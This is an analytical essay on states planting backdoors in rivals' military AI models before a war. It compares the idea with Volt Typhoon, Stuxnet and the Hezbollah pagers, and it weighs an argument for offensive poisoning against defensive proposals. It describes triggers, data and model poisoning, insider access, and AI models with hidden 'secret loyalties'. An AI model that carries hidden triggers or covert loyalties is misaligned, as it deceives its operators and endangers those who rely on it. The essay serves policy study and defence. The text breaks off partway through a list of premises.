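# Planting backdoors in rival states' AI models before a war

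## What a model backdoor is and what pre-positioning means

A backdoor in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only in response to a particular input. In cyber conflict, pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a rival's systems in peacetime so that they can be disrupted later. The best-known case is the Chinese campaign called Volt Typhoon. In February 2024, CISA (2024), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and partners in four allied countries warned that the campaign's hackers were seeking this kind of access to American critical infrastructure for use in "a major crisis or conflict with the United States".

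Armed forces have begun using AI models for work that matters in a war, such as sorting reconnaissance images, proposing targets and planning supplies. Could a state plant a backdoor in a rival's military model in peacetime, leave it dormant, and trigger it when war came? If so, would it be worth the effort and danger, given the many other ways to make an AI system fail? No public evidence confirms that any state has done this, so the answer has to come from laboratory experiments, knowledge of ordinary cyber operations, and argument.

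### From raw data to a fielded model

Suppose an army wants its drones to recognise vehicles. It needs a classifier, a model that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list: tank, lorry, ambulance or bus. Engineers collect many thousands of photographs, and people label each one by hand. The model starts as a very long list of random numbers, called weights. In training, a computer gives the model a photograph, compares its answer with the human label, and shifts the weights slightly to make the answer less wrong. It repeats this millions of times. If f(x) is the model's answer to photograph x and y is the correct label, training searches for the weights that minimise the average gap between f(x) and y over the whole collection.

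No one writes down what a tank looks like for a model that recognizes tanks. Whatever rule it learns is spread across its weights, where engineers cannot check it line by line as they can with ordinary software.

Few organisations now train a model from scratch. Most take a base model, which another company or laboratory has already trained on a vast general dataset (pre-training), and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own task. They then test it on photographs held back from training. If it scores well enough, they field it by installing it on the drone and connecting it to a camera, a data link and conventional software. They update it by retraining on new photographs when the enemy introduces new vehicles or snow falls.

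Outsiders are involved in nearly every one of these steps. The data, base models, software, contractors and hardware they supply are usually called the AI supply chain. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, attribute this reliance mainly to cost. Collecting and labelling enough data is difficult and expensive, so most organisations use public or commercial datasets, and they often download their base models from public repositories. Attackers have already exploited this practice. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a software package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models, and the package copied user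 names and private files from the machines of developers who installed it.

Both incidents show that a stranger's material can get into AI development through normal working habits, but neither involved a model backdoor. The files on Hugging Face carried ordinary malicious code, which runs when someone opens the file, and the false package stole data. Steering what a model learns from such material is harder.

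Language models are trained in stages, and many people influence the result. Hershkovitz (2026) describes these stages in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. Developers first pre-train a model on enormous collections of internet text that they only partly curate. They then fine-tune it on much smaller, more focused datasets and adjust it again using the judgements of human raters. Hershkovitz considers the smaller datasets easier to influence in a targeted way, because a few misleading examples carry more weight there, but concedes that such attacks on deployed language models remain largely theoretical.

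Military models are harder to backdoor in this way. The public stages of development are easy to reach but far removed from the finished weapon. The later stages are closer to the weapon, but a sensible army guards them and uses its own labelled radar images instead of images from the web. An attacker still has two ways in. Contractors do much of the labelling and integration, and an army retrains its models on pictures of enemy vehicles, so the enemy can influence the training data. A US National Academies committee on testing Air Force AI warned that an adversary could poison training data through camouflage and deception even where cyber defences are strong.

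### Backdoor, trigger and payload

Suppose someone working for a rival state has interfered with the training of the vehicle classifier. It now labels every vehicle correctly, except that it answers "bus" for any vehicle with a small yellow triangle visible on its roof.

In this backdoor, the triangle is the trigger, the input that switches the backdoor on, and the false label is the payload, what the model does when the trigger appears. The model gives the right answer on an ordinary photograph x, so f(x) = y, but when the trigger is added to the same photograph, it gives the answer the attacker chose, regardless of y. An army that tests the classifier on ten thousand photographs without triangles will record an excellent score that is accurate for ordinary photographs, but the test won't detect the backdoor.

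In 2017, Gu and colleagues built a backdoored model that read road signs and mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. Smith and Ingram use this model as their illustration. In a language model, the trigger could be a phrase or a date, and the payload could be a wrong answer or a flaw in the code the model writes.

One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means corrupting a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The alternative is to tamper with the weights directly, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's reference work on terminology, calls model poisoning. The term "backdoor" is often confused with "poisoning", which is a method of planting one.

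Vassilev and colleagues note that a trigger has to be rare in the model's normal surroundings, since a common one would cause visible errors and make users suspicious. They also found that, among attacks on models that classify or predict, backdoors are the only kind in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. An attacker who controls the training software can do without the training data, but still has to reach the system twice, once in peacetime to plant the behaviour and again in wartime to present the trigger. In the vehicle example the second contact is easy, because an army can paint its own tanks. For a model that reads supply records inside a closed network, it could be as hard as the first.

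### Poisoned data without a trigger, and inputs that fool a sound model

An attacker can also poison data simply to make a model worse. If the vehicle classifier starts to get one photograph in five wrong, in all weathers and on all vehicles, that is general degradation. It takes effect at once, even in peacetime, and the army's own tests may well reveal it. Hershkovitz distinguishes a narrower form, targeted poisoning, in which the model fails only on chosen cases, such as one type of tank. This is harder to notice, but the error occurs every time that tank appears, including on a test range, and the attacker cannot choose when to trigger it.

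An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged and instead uses an input crafted to fool it, even if nobody tampered with its training. The standard illustration, which Smith and Ingram reproduce from work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, is a photograph of a school bus with faint noise added. A person still sees a school bus, but the model classified it as an ostrich. The attacker exploits errors the model already had. Because the attacker plants nothing beforehand, an inspector has nothing to find, but the attacker must discover an input that works against that particular model under the conditions in which it will be used.

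A pattern on the roof of a tank could be a backdoor trigger or an evasion attack, depending on whether the rival tampered with the model's training. A drone operator who sees the tank labeled as a bus can't tell whether the cause was a trigger, an evasion attack or an ordinary mistake by the model.

Backdoors are one of many kinds of counter-AI attack, a term for any action meant to make an opponent's AI fail, including decoys, jamming and air strikes. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, lists theft of a model's weights, poisoned training sets, blinded or deceived sensors, severed data links, and physical damage to data centres, cables, satellites and drones. DARPA (2025), the Pentagon's research agency, sorts the attacks it wants to test into physical, adversarial AI (evasion and poisoning), cyber and electronic warfare. It wrote in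 March 2025 that adversarial AI attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA gives a similar reason for *SABER*, its programme for testing battlefield systems, noting that researchers have mostly tried such attacks in simulation or in physical trials much more controlled than a battlefield. This caution applies to the whole experimental literature, though it dates from 2025 and covers only what has been shown in public.

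### Preparing the environment

Military planners used the term "operational preparation of the environment" for peacetime groundwork long before concerns about AI. The Pentagon defines it as activities in likely or potential areas of operations that "set conditions for mission execution". *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a briefing for the US Congress, gives quite tame examples: close reconnaissance of a target, building infrastructure nearby, and moving forces into place.

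*Joint Terminology for Cyberspace Operations*, a memorandum General Cartwright signed as vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the phrase a cyber version. This version covers mapping a network and finding its weak points, and also steps to assure future access to a system, or control of it, "during anticipated hostilities". Cartwright also noted that a cyber attack may take effect long after it is delivered. Congress has since affirmed, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, that the armed forces may, with proper authorisation, conduct cyber operations short of hostilities for this purpose.

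Under US law, a covert action needs a written finding from the president and, as a rule, advance notice to the congressional intelligence committees. Preparation of the environment counts as traditional military activity, so it needs neither. DeVine quotes the House intelligence committee complaining in 2009 that the Pentagon used the label wherever "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist". The category is broad, so an operation that fits it is not necessarily modest. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, calls the peacetime corruption of a rival's training data a modern extension of the doctrine. Even so, Conti would have the president authorise it as covert action.

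But in the same memorandum, Cartwright counted "sleeper malware" among the things that could show an adversary's hostile intent, because the adversary can use it at will.

### What makes a capability latent

For pre-positioning, a capability is latent when a state acquires it early, keeps it hidden and can choose whether to use it. General degradation of a rival's model isn't latent, because it takes effect whether or not the attacker wants it to. An evasion pattern that a state works out in peacetime and keeps secret is latent, but it isn't pre-positioned, because it stays in the attacker's own files. A working backdoor is latent and already inside the rival's system, so it is pre-positioned.

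The attacker has less control over when a backdoor activates than it appears, and how much depends on the trigger. Hershkovitz suggests several triggers that would never arise in peacetime, including a visual pattern on the attacker's vehicles, sensor conditions that appear only during mobilisation, and radio interference found only in a conflict. The attacker controls the pattern, but nobody fully controls the other two. A mobilisation that ends in negotiations might still set off the payload, and the attacker would then have sabotaged a rival during a crisis without deciding to.

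### Four measures and three views

Whether planting backdoors makes sense for a state depends on four measures. Cost is the money, time and risk to people needed to get the behaviour into the right model, compared with making the same system fail some other way. Detectability is the chance that the rival finds the backdoor before it becomes useful. Reliability is the chance that the trigger produces the payload, perhaps years later, after several updates, and in smoke and bad light. Attribution is whether the victim can establish who was responsible, well enough to act on it.

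These conflict with one another. A rarer trigger is harder to find by accident, but it may also be harder to present when the attacker needs it. A public base model is easy to reach, but other people then train it several more times before it is used in a weapon, and the backdoor has to survive that training.

Opinion divides three ways. Conti argues for planting backdoors and other corrupted data in adversaries' military AI now, because doing so takes few resources and burdens the defender heavily. Others would rely on simpler attacks such as jamming, decoys, ordinary intrusion and strikes. They can cite Smith and Ingram, who judge that an attacker with network access will often find it more practical to attack the AI system by ordinary cyber means than through the mathematics of the model. A third group thinks states should refrain from secretly sabotaging a rival's weapons, because it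 could kill civilians or turn a crisis into a war.

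## Volt Typhoon and how far the comparison holds

The United States and its four closest intelligence partners issued the first public warning about Volt Typhoon on 24 May 2023, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents. Microsoft published *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* the same day. Microsoft traced the hackers, whom it considered Chinese state agents, back to mid-2021 and found victims in Guam, a US Pacific territory with large American bases, and elsewhere in the United States. It judged with only "moderate confidence" that the hackers were working on ways to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. China has denied involvement.

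By February 2024, the American agencies were more certain. In *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed break-ins at organisations that mostly provide communications, energy, transport and water. Some victims were small organisations with weak security that served larger customers or important places. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years, so they had broken in during 2019 or earlier, well before the date Microsoft gave.

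### Breaking in with the victim's own tools

The hackers typically studied an organisation and its IT staff, entered through a flaw in a device that faces the internet, such as a firewall, and looked for an administrator's password. From then on they mostly logged in as that administrator. They rarely installed malicious software. Instead they used the management tools already on the victim's computers, a practice that security specialists call living off the land. This left few foreign files for antivirus programs to find.

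The Volt Typhoon hackers also deleted selected logs to hide their activity, and in some cases they seem to have avoided using stolen logins outside normal working hours, when a login is more likely to set off an alert.

This way of hiding works against many defenders. Dragos, which protects industrial control systems, runs mock attacks on organisations to test their defences. In 56 per cent of those tests, the attackers misused built-in tools without setting off an alert, according to its *Launched* (2026).

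### Why the agencies concluded that it was preparing disruption

Spies also break into networks, so the agencies had to base their case on the hackers' choices and actions. Spies normally copy documents once they get into a network, but these hackers stole passwords and then did very little except look around. Private investigators who saw the same behavior noted that the hackers were not taking data out.

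Volt Typhoon kept coming back for passwords. The group probably copied one victim's central database of user accounts from three servers over four years, and it copied another victim's twice in nine months. Passwords change, so an intruder who wants to log in years later has to keep stealing them.

The hackers also moved towards operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second. CISA and its partners warned that such access could let them interfere with server-room cooling or with energy and water controls. From this evidence, the US agencies assessed with "high confidence" that the group was positioning itself in advance to cause disruption, and that its conduct did not fit traditional espionage.

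Dragos's findings on 2025 strengthen that conclusion. The company tracks a group it calls Voltzite, whose techniques overlap with Volt Typhoon's. According to Dragos (2026), the group got into US pipeline operations through cellular gateways and moved on to the workstations engineers use to run the equipment. There it extracted configuration files and alarm data and investigated which conditions would make a process shut down. Knowing those conditions seems of little use for spying. Dragos also watched a second team break into American electricity and water utilities and hand the access over to Voltzite, so the campaign seems to have separate teams for gaining access and for using it.

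### From the KV Botnet to Silent Train

To hide where they were connecting from, the hackers routed their traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices, a network researchers called the KV Botnet. In December 2023 the US government, with a court's authorisation, removed the malicious software from hundreds of American routers and took steps against reinfection, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. Publicity also had some effect. *KV-botnet*, by the telecoms company Lumen, reports that the part of the botnet used to scan for targets fell silent for about fifteen days after Lumen's researchers described the network.

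The group already had a replacement under way. Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, noticed it in November 2023, shortly before the takedown, and published its findings in Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026). The researchers gave the name Silent Train to a supply of hijacked routers, other connected devices and company equipment that the hackers link into short-lived chains. The hackers use each chain once, to enter one target, and then discard it, according to Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*. Michael Horka, who led the research, told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, that the group could build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. The FBI could clean up the KV Botnet, but with Silent Train, Horka said, "there isn't one network to take down".

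The hackers had moved on to more ambitious targets, including management platforms, the central software from which a company or its IT contractor runs a large number of devices. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) explains that an intruder who controls one of these platforms no longer has to move from machine to machine, which is slow and easier to detect. Lumen found four confirmed cases and one likely case in which the group used a previously unknown flaw in such products.

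Over three years Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, satellite communications providers and universities with military ties. Hawaii, California and Texas came up most often. According to unnamed sources in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the hackers also reached Energy Department facilities. The true number of victims is probably higher, since Horka warned that the findings were not "a complete census".

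Silent Train also complicates the agencies' 2024 reasoning that the hackers were preparing for sabotage, which was based partly on the fact that they were not taking data. Horka told Zetter that the group had copied documents about military operations, and called the campaign "a combination" of pre-positioning and espionage. Bamber and Shelley classify the incident as data theft and hijacking. The group's interest in shutdown conditions still points to sabotage, but the agencies can no longer cite an absence of spying as evidence. Steve Casapulla, CISA's acting chief strategy officer, has stressed that officials remain uncertain about the group's aims, including whether it wants only limited disruption, according to Scoop News Group.

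### Did the campaign fail?

American officials and private researchers disagree about how successful Volt Typhoon has been. In July 2025 Kristina Walter, who ran the NSA's centre for working with industry, told a conference in New York that the hackers had "really failed". She said they had wanted to stay hidden in American networks for a very long time, but the agencies had found them and taught everyone else how to look for them. Brett Leatherman of the FBI added that exposure had forced the hackers to pull back and give up methods that worked. Both remarks appear in The Record's *NSA*, a news report on the conference.

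Seven months later Rob Lee, chief executive of Dragos, said the group was still getting into American infrastructure and that there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". Lee expected large electricity companies to cope but thought many water utilities would never have the skill to search their own systems, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*.

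Neither speaker is neutral, since Walter's agency helped run the hunt and Lee's company sells the monitoring that would find the intruders. They were also describing slightly different things. Walter described a campaign that depended on going unnoticed, and it did fail in that sense, because investigators exposed it and published its methods. Lee described places where nobody is looking. Dragos found adequate monitoring of industrial networks in only 46 per cent of its assessments, which makes the claim about undiscovered sites plausible, though the figure doesn't show how many there are.

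The Silent Train findings support Lee on the point that matters for a war. The group lost hiding places and methods but kept the ability to get back in. Outsiders cannot establish whether its access would work on the day Beijing wanted it, but the hackers have ways of checking, and this is where the comparison with AI models starts to weaken.

### What the intruder can do and the backdoor cannot

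Take a water utility that Volt Typhoon has entered, and beside it the vehicle classifier with the yellow-triangle backdoor.

Attackers inside the utility's network can see which pumps matter, who is on shift and what would trip an alarm before they decide what to do. Attackers who poisoned the classifier's training data can't observe their target this way, because the army uses the model on a closed network that sends nothing back to them. They know what they planted, but they may not know whether the army used that batch of data, which version of the model it installed, or whether it has since replaced the model with another.

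There are two ways around this, and neither helps much. If the attackers planted the backdoor in a public base model, they can download the latest version and try the trigger, but that tests only the public version, not the one the army has since fine-tuned. They could also break into the army's network and test the model there, but then they could probably use that access to disrupt the system without any backdoor.

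A backdoor in a model would also be harder to maintain than Volt Typhoon's access to networks. Intruders lose access to a network as administrators change passwords and fix flaws, and much of what investigators saw Volt Typhoon do, including repeatedly stealing account databases and building new relays, was meant to preserve its access. An army's routine retraining might weaken a backdoor in the same way, but the attackers would get no sign that this had happened. They could try to poison the next batch of photographs as well, but they wouldn't know whether the first attempt had worked or whether the second had spoiled it.

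An intruder can also change the plan. Someone with access to a pipeline's controls can stop the flow, shut down one small site as a warning, or decide that the crisis isn't worth it and leave. Hackers who prepared for a war over Taiwan can use the same access in a different dispute. The classifier's payload is the word "bus", chosen perhaps five years earlier, and the attackers can't change it. If the rival's drone operators have since started to check every bus by eye, the backdoor will still work but won't help the attackers.

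Whether an attacker can give the order is less clear-cut, because a backdoor does allow some control. An army that paints triangles on its tanks as a trigger can decide when to paint them and on which tanks. But it can't choose which of the rival's drones the paint affects, and the drones' cameras have to detect the triangles in that day's light and dust. A trigger that nobody has to deliver, such as a date, removes even this control, because the attacker can't cancel it or bring it forward.

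An attacker would also find it harder to tell whether a backdoor had worked than whether a network intrusion had. An intruder who tells a pump to stop can often watch the reading fall to zero. If a drone flies past a tank with a triangle painted on its roof, the commander cannot tell whether the backdoor worked or the drone was out of munitions or looking for something else. The commander also could not have rehearsed the attack in peacetime, because testing it on the rival's real drones would risk revealing the backdoor. A general who planned an advance around the triangles would be risking the crews' lives on an attack that had never been tested on those drones.

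Volt Typhoon got into hundreds of networks, so it can lose access to many and still have enough left. An army, by contrast, may use one classifier across its whole drone fleet. A backdoor in that classifier could affect every drone at once, giving an attacker wider reach than access to any single utility would, but a single retraining could also remove it from all of them.

### What the backdoor avoids

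Volt Typhoon's hackers have to keep working to maintain their access. CISA and its partners noted that the group commits "ongoing resources" to this and to understanding its targets, and each return visit risks detection. Silent Train reduced that exposure to a few hours at a time, behind relays that the hackers used only once, but Black Lotus Labs still followed it for three years.

Once a backdoor is in a model's weights, the attacker has nothing more to do until the war. Unlike with Volt Typhoon, there are no relays for the FBI to clean under a court order, no logins at odd hours, and no stolen passwords for an administrator to cancel. The backdoor doesn't need a connection in wartime either. A utility that fears an attack can lock out a remote intruder by disconnecting its control systems from the internet, but a backdoor in a reconnaissance drone can be triggered through the drone's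 camera, which an army can't disconnect without giving up the drone.

A backdoor can be discovered even though it produces no traffic. Volt Typhoon's hackers can delete logs and leave, but a backdoor stays in every stored copy of the model, and an army that becomes suspicious can study a copy for as long as it likes. Planting the backdoor also required contact with somebody in the supply chain, and that contact may have left traces that investigators already know how to follow.

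### Which parts of the comparison carry over

Volt Typhoon is good evidence about timing. If the American assessment is right, a state thought it worthwhile to break into another country's water and power companies years before any war, and continued after its rival exposed it. A government willing to do that would have little principled reason to leave military AI alone. There is also a precedent for turning peacetime access into wartime damage. Dragos describes a group it calls Pyroxene, which spent years approaching industrial staff through fake recruiters and compromising suppliers. In June 2025, during the conflict between Israel and Iran, the group released data-destroying software against Israeli targets. An attacker on an AI model would probably also need to go through suppliers, but the software Pyroxene released was conventional malware.

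The comparison also holds for dormancy, though a backdoor is more dormant than Volt Typhoon. Montgomery (2026), a retired US rear admiral, told a House subcommittee that the Chinese hackers had burrowed into American systems to "lie dormant until Beijing decides the moment is right". But the hackers stay active before doing any damage, and stole passwords from one victim over four years, whereas a backdoor sits idle. The two also hide in a similar way. Volt Typhoon's hackers use the victim's own tools, and a backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model, so neither leaves an obviously foreign file to find.

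The ambiguity of intent that American officials faced with Volt Typhoon carries over in part. A victim that finds an intruder among its training systems would not know whether the intruder was there to steal the model's weights, which is espionage, or to alter them, which is preparation for sabotage, because the same access allows both. The doubt shrinks once the victim has identified the backdoor itself, since a rule that makes a model label tanks as buses, unlike a stolen password, has no use in spying. The victim would still not know whether the rival planned an attack or had planted the backdoor as insurance, and guessing would be dangerous if the discovery came during a crisis.

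An attacker cannot maintain a backdoor in an AI model, or confirm that it still works, the way Volt Typhoon's operators can with their access to a network. The attacker's only command over the backdoor is the choice of whether to show the model the trigger. If Volt Typhoon's access still works today, it is because its operators kept going back to steal new passwords, replace the relays and learn which alarms would stop a plant. A state that plants a backdoor in a rival's military model has to choose the model, the trigger and the payload years before the war, and has little chance to correct them afterwards.

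## The case for planting backdoors before a war

In a June 2025 Lieber Institute article, Major Aaron Conti argues that the United States should plant backdoors in the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. Most people who write about backdoors in military AI want to stop them.

The case for planting backdoors before a war rests on rival states' growing dependence on AI for reconnaissance and targeting. If someone corrupts the training data early enough, a drone built to pick out American vehicles may misidentify them when the fighting starts. Conti compares this to the sabotage of ciphers in the Second World War.

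Conti covers several kinds of poisoning, including distortions that slowly add up, but calls a stealthy backdoor "the ultimate goal" because it could stay in a rival's models for so long. Conti says only that corrupted data would make misidentification statistically more likely, and rejects the idea that it would "ensure misidentification".

### Cheap to plant, expensive to look for

Conti gives no figures for the claim that poisoning is cheap for the attacker and expensive for the defender, but the claim makes sense. Attackers need only one weakness while defenders have to guard against every possible attack, as a former head of digital transformation at the CIA points out in The Cipher Brief. An army that fears poisoning must keep vetting its datasets, contractors and engineers, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

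The claim looks weaker once Conti explains how to get poisoned data into a rival's model. Conti thinks the method most likely to succeed is recruiting an AI engineer who works for the rival, which is also the hardest and riskiest method. Even if corrupting the data is cheap, recruiting a weapons engineer in Beijing is expensive, and the engineer would be in danger if the plan failed.

To show that such access is possible, Conti cites Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, which reports that China produces more AI talent than any other country and that more than 90 per cent of the Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay after they graduate. Conti concludes that exploiting these international pipelines is "strategically imperative". But the high stay rate mostly counts against the plan, because people who stay in the United States aren't labelling radar images for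 the Chinese army, and the few who go home are probably the ones Chinese security officials watch most closely.

### Deniability and doubt

Conti says that poison inserted by a person at the source would be "nearly impossible to attribute". Hershkovitz, who argues for defence, also expects attribution to be slow. A backdoor activated in a crisis would look like model drift, the decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change. Hershkovitz adds that dormant poisoning undermines deterrence, since a state can't threaten to punish an attack it hasn't noticed.

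Conti also expects a psychological benefit. A rival that stops trusting its targeting models might hesitate, or go back to slower human judgement. If it keeps using them anyway, it fights with worse models.

Keeping a backdoor hidden works against this benefit. Commanders lose confidence in a model after it fails or after someone discovers the tampering, and a dormant backdoor is meant to prevent both until the war. An attacker who wants a surprise on the first day needs the rival to trust its drones completely, but that trust won't discourage the rival from starting the war. Conti moves between the two aims without choosing one.

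Conti cites the US military's joint publication on special operations to justify treating planting backdoors as preparation of the environment. Intelligence agencies would lead the poisoning, with technical help from the Pentagon, much as several agencies cooperated on the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The doctrine doesn't fit perfectly, because poisoning changes one of the rival's weapons, while surveying a beach or keeping access to a network leaves them unchanged.

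### Those who see the same threat and want to defend against it

Other analysts, such as Banerjee and Aarne (2026), accept much of what Conti says about the possibility of such attacks and conclude that the United States should protect its own models. *AI Integrity*, their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, distinguishes model sabotage, which makes a model generally worse, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion includes political bias, backdoors and "secret loyalties", in which a future model would work for the attacker without a trigger. Their military example is a drone that works normally until it sees a particular marking on the battlefield, then fails to attack anything that carries the marking.

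Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, because states have the money and motive and have already attacked nuclear programmes and industrial controls. The risk that the victim will trace the attack and retaliate restrains them. Poisoning public data is cheap, but the report calls it "spray and pray" because attackers can't control whether their material gets past the developer's filters or what the model learns from it. Poisoning the private data that developers use later in training is more reliable but usually requires an insider, which supports Conti's preference for human access.

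The report also offers some evidence of dependence on AI. The number of Pentagon AI contracts rose from 254 to 657 in the year to August 2023, and their potential value rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion. These figures measure spending, though, and don't show how far commanders rely on AI in combat.

The report opens with a scenario that suggests why one backdoor might be worth years of effort. In it, Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding agent, an AI that writes software, in 2028. The agent adds subtle flaws to American code, and when its developer finds out nine months later, nobody can tell sound code from bad, so government and industry have to rewrite years of work. In a companion post, Banerjee doubted that this backdoor would go unnoticed, because a trigger that covered all American code would activate too often in testing. A trigger tied to one obscure phrase would be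 easier to hide but would affect fewer systems.

War weakens this trade-off, which is one of the better arguments for military backdoors. If an army paints a marking on all its vehicles on the day of an invasion, the marking is absent from the rival's peacetime tests but common on the battlefield.

There are few real cases. Banerjee and Aarne cite a lone security researcher who planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The planted text let users get around the model's safety limits. Banerjee's post describes a similar effect, apparently accidental, in Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI. Both cases suggest that public data can create a working trigger in a commercial model. Neither involved a closed military system, and removing a chatbot's safety limits is very different from blinding a drone.

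In a later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that defenders against secret loyalties have an advantage. A single attacker is unlikely to get into every leading AI company, so a government could use one company's model to check another's work. The aim would be to make tampering so difficult, and the consequences of discovery so severe, that a rational state wouldn't try.

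### Parallels with earlier cyber operations

In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay for the Institute for Progress think tank, Miyazono (2025) writes that it is "easy to imagine" a state poisoning a rival's training data. The essay's example is a military AI system that becomes far too dovish, or unreliable, when someone mentions a particular city.

Miyazono wants the government to spend $250 million on an AI version of Eligible Receiver 97, an American exercise that tested the security of civilian infrastructure and military networks. The original exposed weak defences and poor coordination, and led to the forerunner of US Cyber Command. In the AI version, one team would try to plant hidden behaviour in the leading laboratories' models and another would develop ways to prevent it. The original exercise is a good argument for testing one's own defences, but it is not evidence that rivals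 are attacking. As evidence of attacks, Miyazono cites Russian websites that publish propaganda to influence AI training data. Banerjee looked into the best-known network of such sites and found no good evidence that it had changed any model through training, though chatbots sometimes find its pages through web searches.

*When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Captain Scott Pleasants of the US Army Reserve, compares poisoning an AI model to a real cyberattack. In October 2022 Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, tripped circuit breakers at Ukrainian substations through the grid's own control software while Russian missiles were hitting Ukrainian cities. Pleasants believes an attacker would poison a model the same way, by studying the system, getting inside it and turning its own logic against its owner. The damage could last for years, look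 like an engineering fault and spread from one base model to every system built on it.

Sandworm's attack is good evidence that a state will time its use of hidden access to coincide with missile strikes. It is weaker evidence for poisoning AI models, because the hackers didn't need to tamper with one to cut the power.

### The exploding pagers

The nearest precedent for a dormant backdoor is the bombs that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, built into pagers and walkie-talkies used by Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon. Thousands of the pagers blew up on 17 September 2024, and hundreds of the walkie-talkies blew up the next day.

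Mossad began getting booby-trapped radios into Lebanon in 2015, according to The Washington Post (2024). For nine years it used them only to eavesdrop, while keeping the option of detonating them. It also sold Hezbollah booby-trapped pagers through a marketing official who didn't know about the plot, and the group began handing out 5,000 of them in February 2024. Israeli officials believe Hezbollah took some of the pagers apart and may have X-rayed them.

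Hezbollah was wary, but it bought the sabotaged equipment, inspected it and carried it for months, and Israel chose when to detonate it. By officials' count, the explosions killed or maimed as many as 3,000 Hezbollah members, most of them away from the front, along with an unknown number of civilians. Israel then bombed the group's headquarters and arsenals, and killed its leader, Hasan Nasrallah, ten days after the pagers exploded.

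Keeping the secret was difficult. According to The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*, Israel killed a Hezbollah technician in a drone strike after the technician began to suspect that the radios contained explosives. When Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, met advisers on 12 September to discuss action against Hezbollah, intelligence officials warned that the group was increasingly likely to discover the bombs.

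A retired official who helped run the operation and uses the name Adam Feyn described the resulting quarrel to The Jerusalem Post. Feyn's book about it is partly fictional, so the details call for some caution. The army's chief of staff didn't want to begin a general war at a bad moment just because the weapon was ready, while Mossad feared that waiting until October would expose it.

Feyn also said the radios would work best alongside an Israeli invasion. Hezbollah kept most of them in warehouses for its fighters to collect when they mobilised. In October 2023, when the Israeli army pressed for a massive first strike on Hezbollah, the pagers weren't fully developed, and the radios might have failed because most were still in storage.

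A backdoor in a rival state's model might be useless when the government that planted it wanted to use it, and any sign that the rival was auditing its models would put that government under pressure to use it at once.

In other ways, the pager operation was easier than planting a backdoor would be. Mossad tested the pagers on dummies to find the right amount of explosive, according to Fortune (2024). It could also listen in through the radios and detonate the devices by remote signal, and a backdoor planted through training data would probably allow neither. Hezbollah had to buy its equipment from abroad, and Feyn said its inspectors were looking for listening devices, not bombs. A major power, by contrast, can train its own military models, and its engineers can read the public research on backdoors.

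### Sabotage as friction

*Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) defines sabotage as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". Friction here means the ordinary trouble that every organisation has, such as faulty equipment and quarrels at work. A saboteur adds to it until the organisation performs badly. The victims may not know whether an enemy or their own incompetence is to blame, and searching for the answer can do as much harm as the original fault.

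They use "subversion" more narrowly than IAPS does, for operations that manipulate a target into producing a result the attacker wants. They would count it as sabotage if a drone failed to attack marked tanks, while a drone trained to attack its own side would be closer to subversion.

Rovner and colleagues reviewed historical cases and earlier scholarship, and their main finding is that sabotage achieves little alone and works best when it enables or strengthens other action. Iran's total production of enriched uranium rose while Stuxnet, a computer virus widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was attacking its centrifuges. But the pager attack left Hezbollah without safe communications just before Israel invaded southern Lebanon. They didn't measure success rates, so the finding is a judgement about cases, but it fits what Feyn said about the radios.

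An attacker using a backdoor needs forces ready to move while the rival's drones are failing. Conti seems to agree, and suggests pairing poisoned data with camouflage and decoys.

Rovner and colleagues also give a good reason to act before a war. Sabotage takes time to have an effect, and guards are more careless in peacetime. In a crisis, states tighten security, set up backup networks and test their equipment. But an operation large enough to matter is also more likely to be discovered, and putting a backdoor in every drone of a fleet would be that large.

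### The premises

The case for planting backdoors in peacetime depends on eight premises:

1. Rivals will rely on AI models so heavily in war that a failure at the right moment would do them serious harm.
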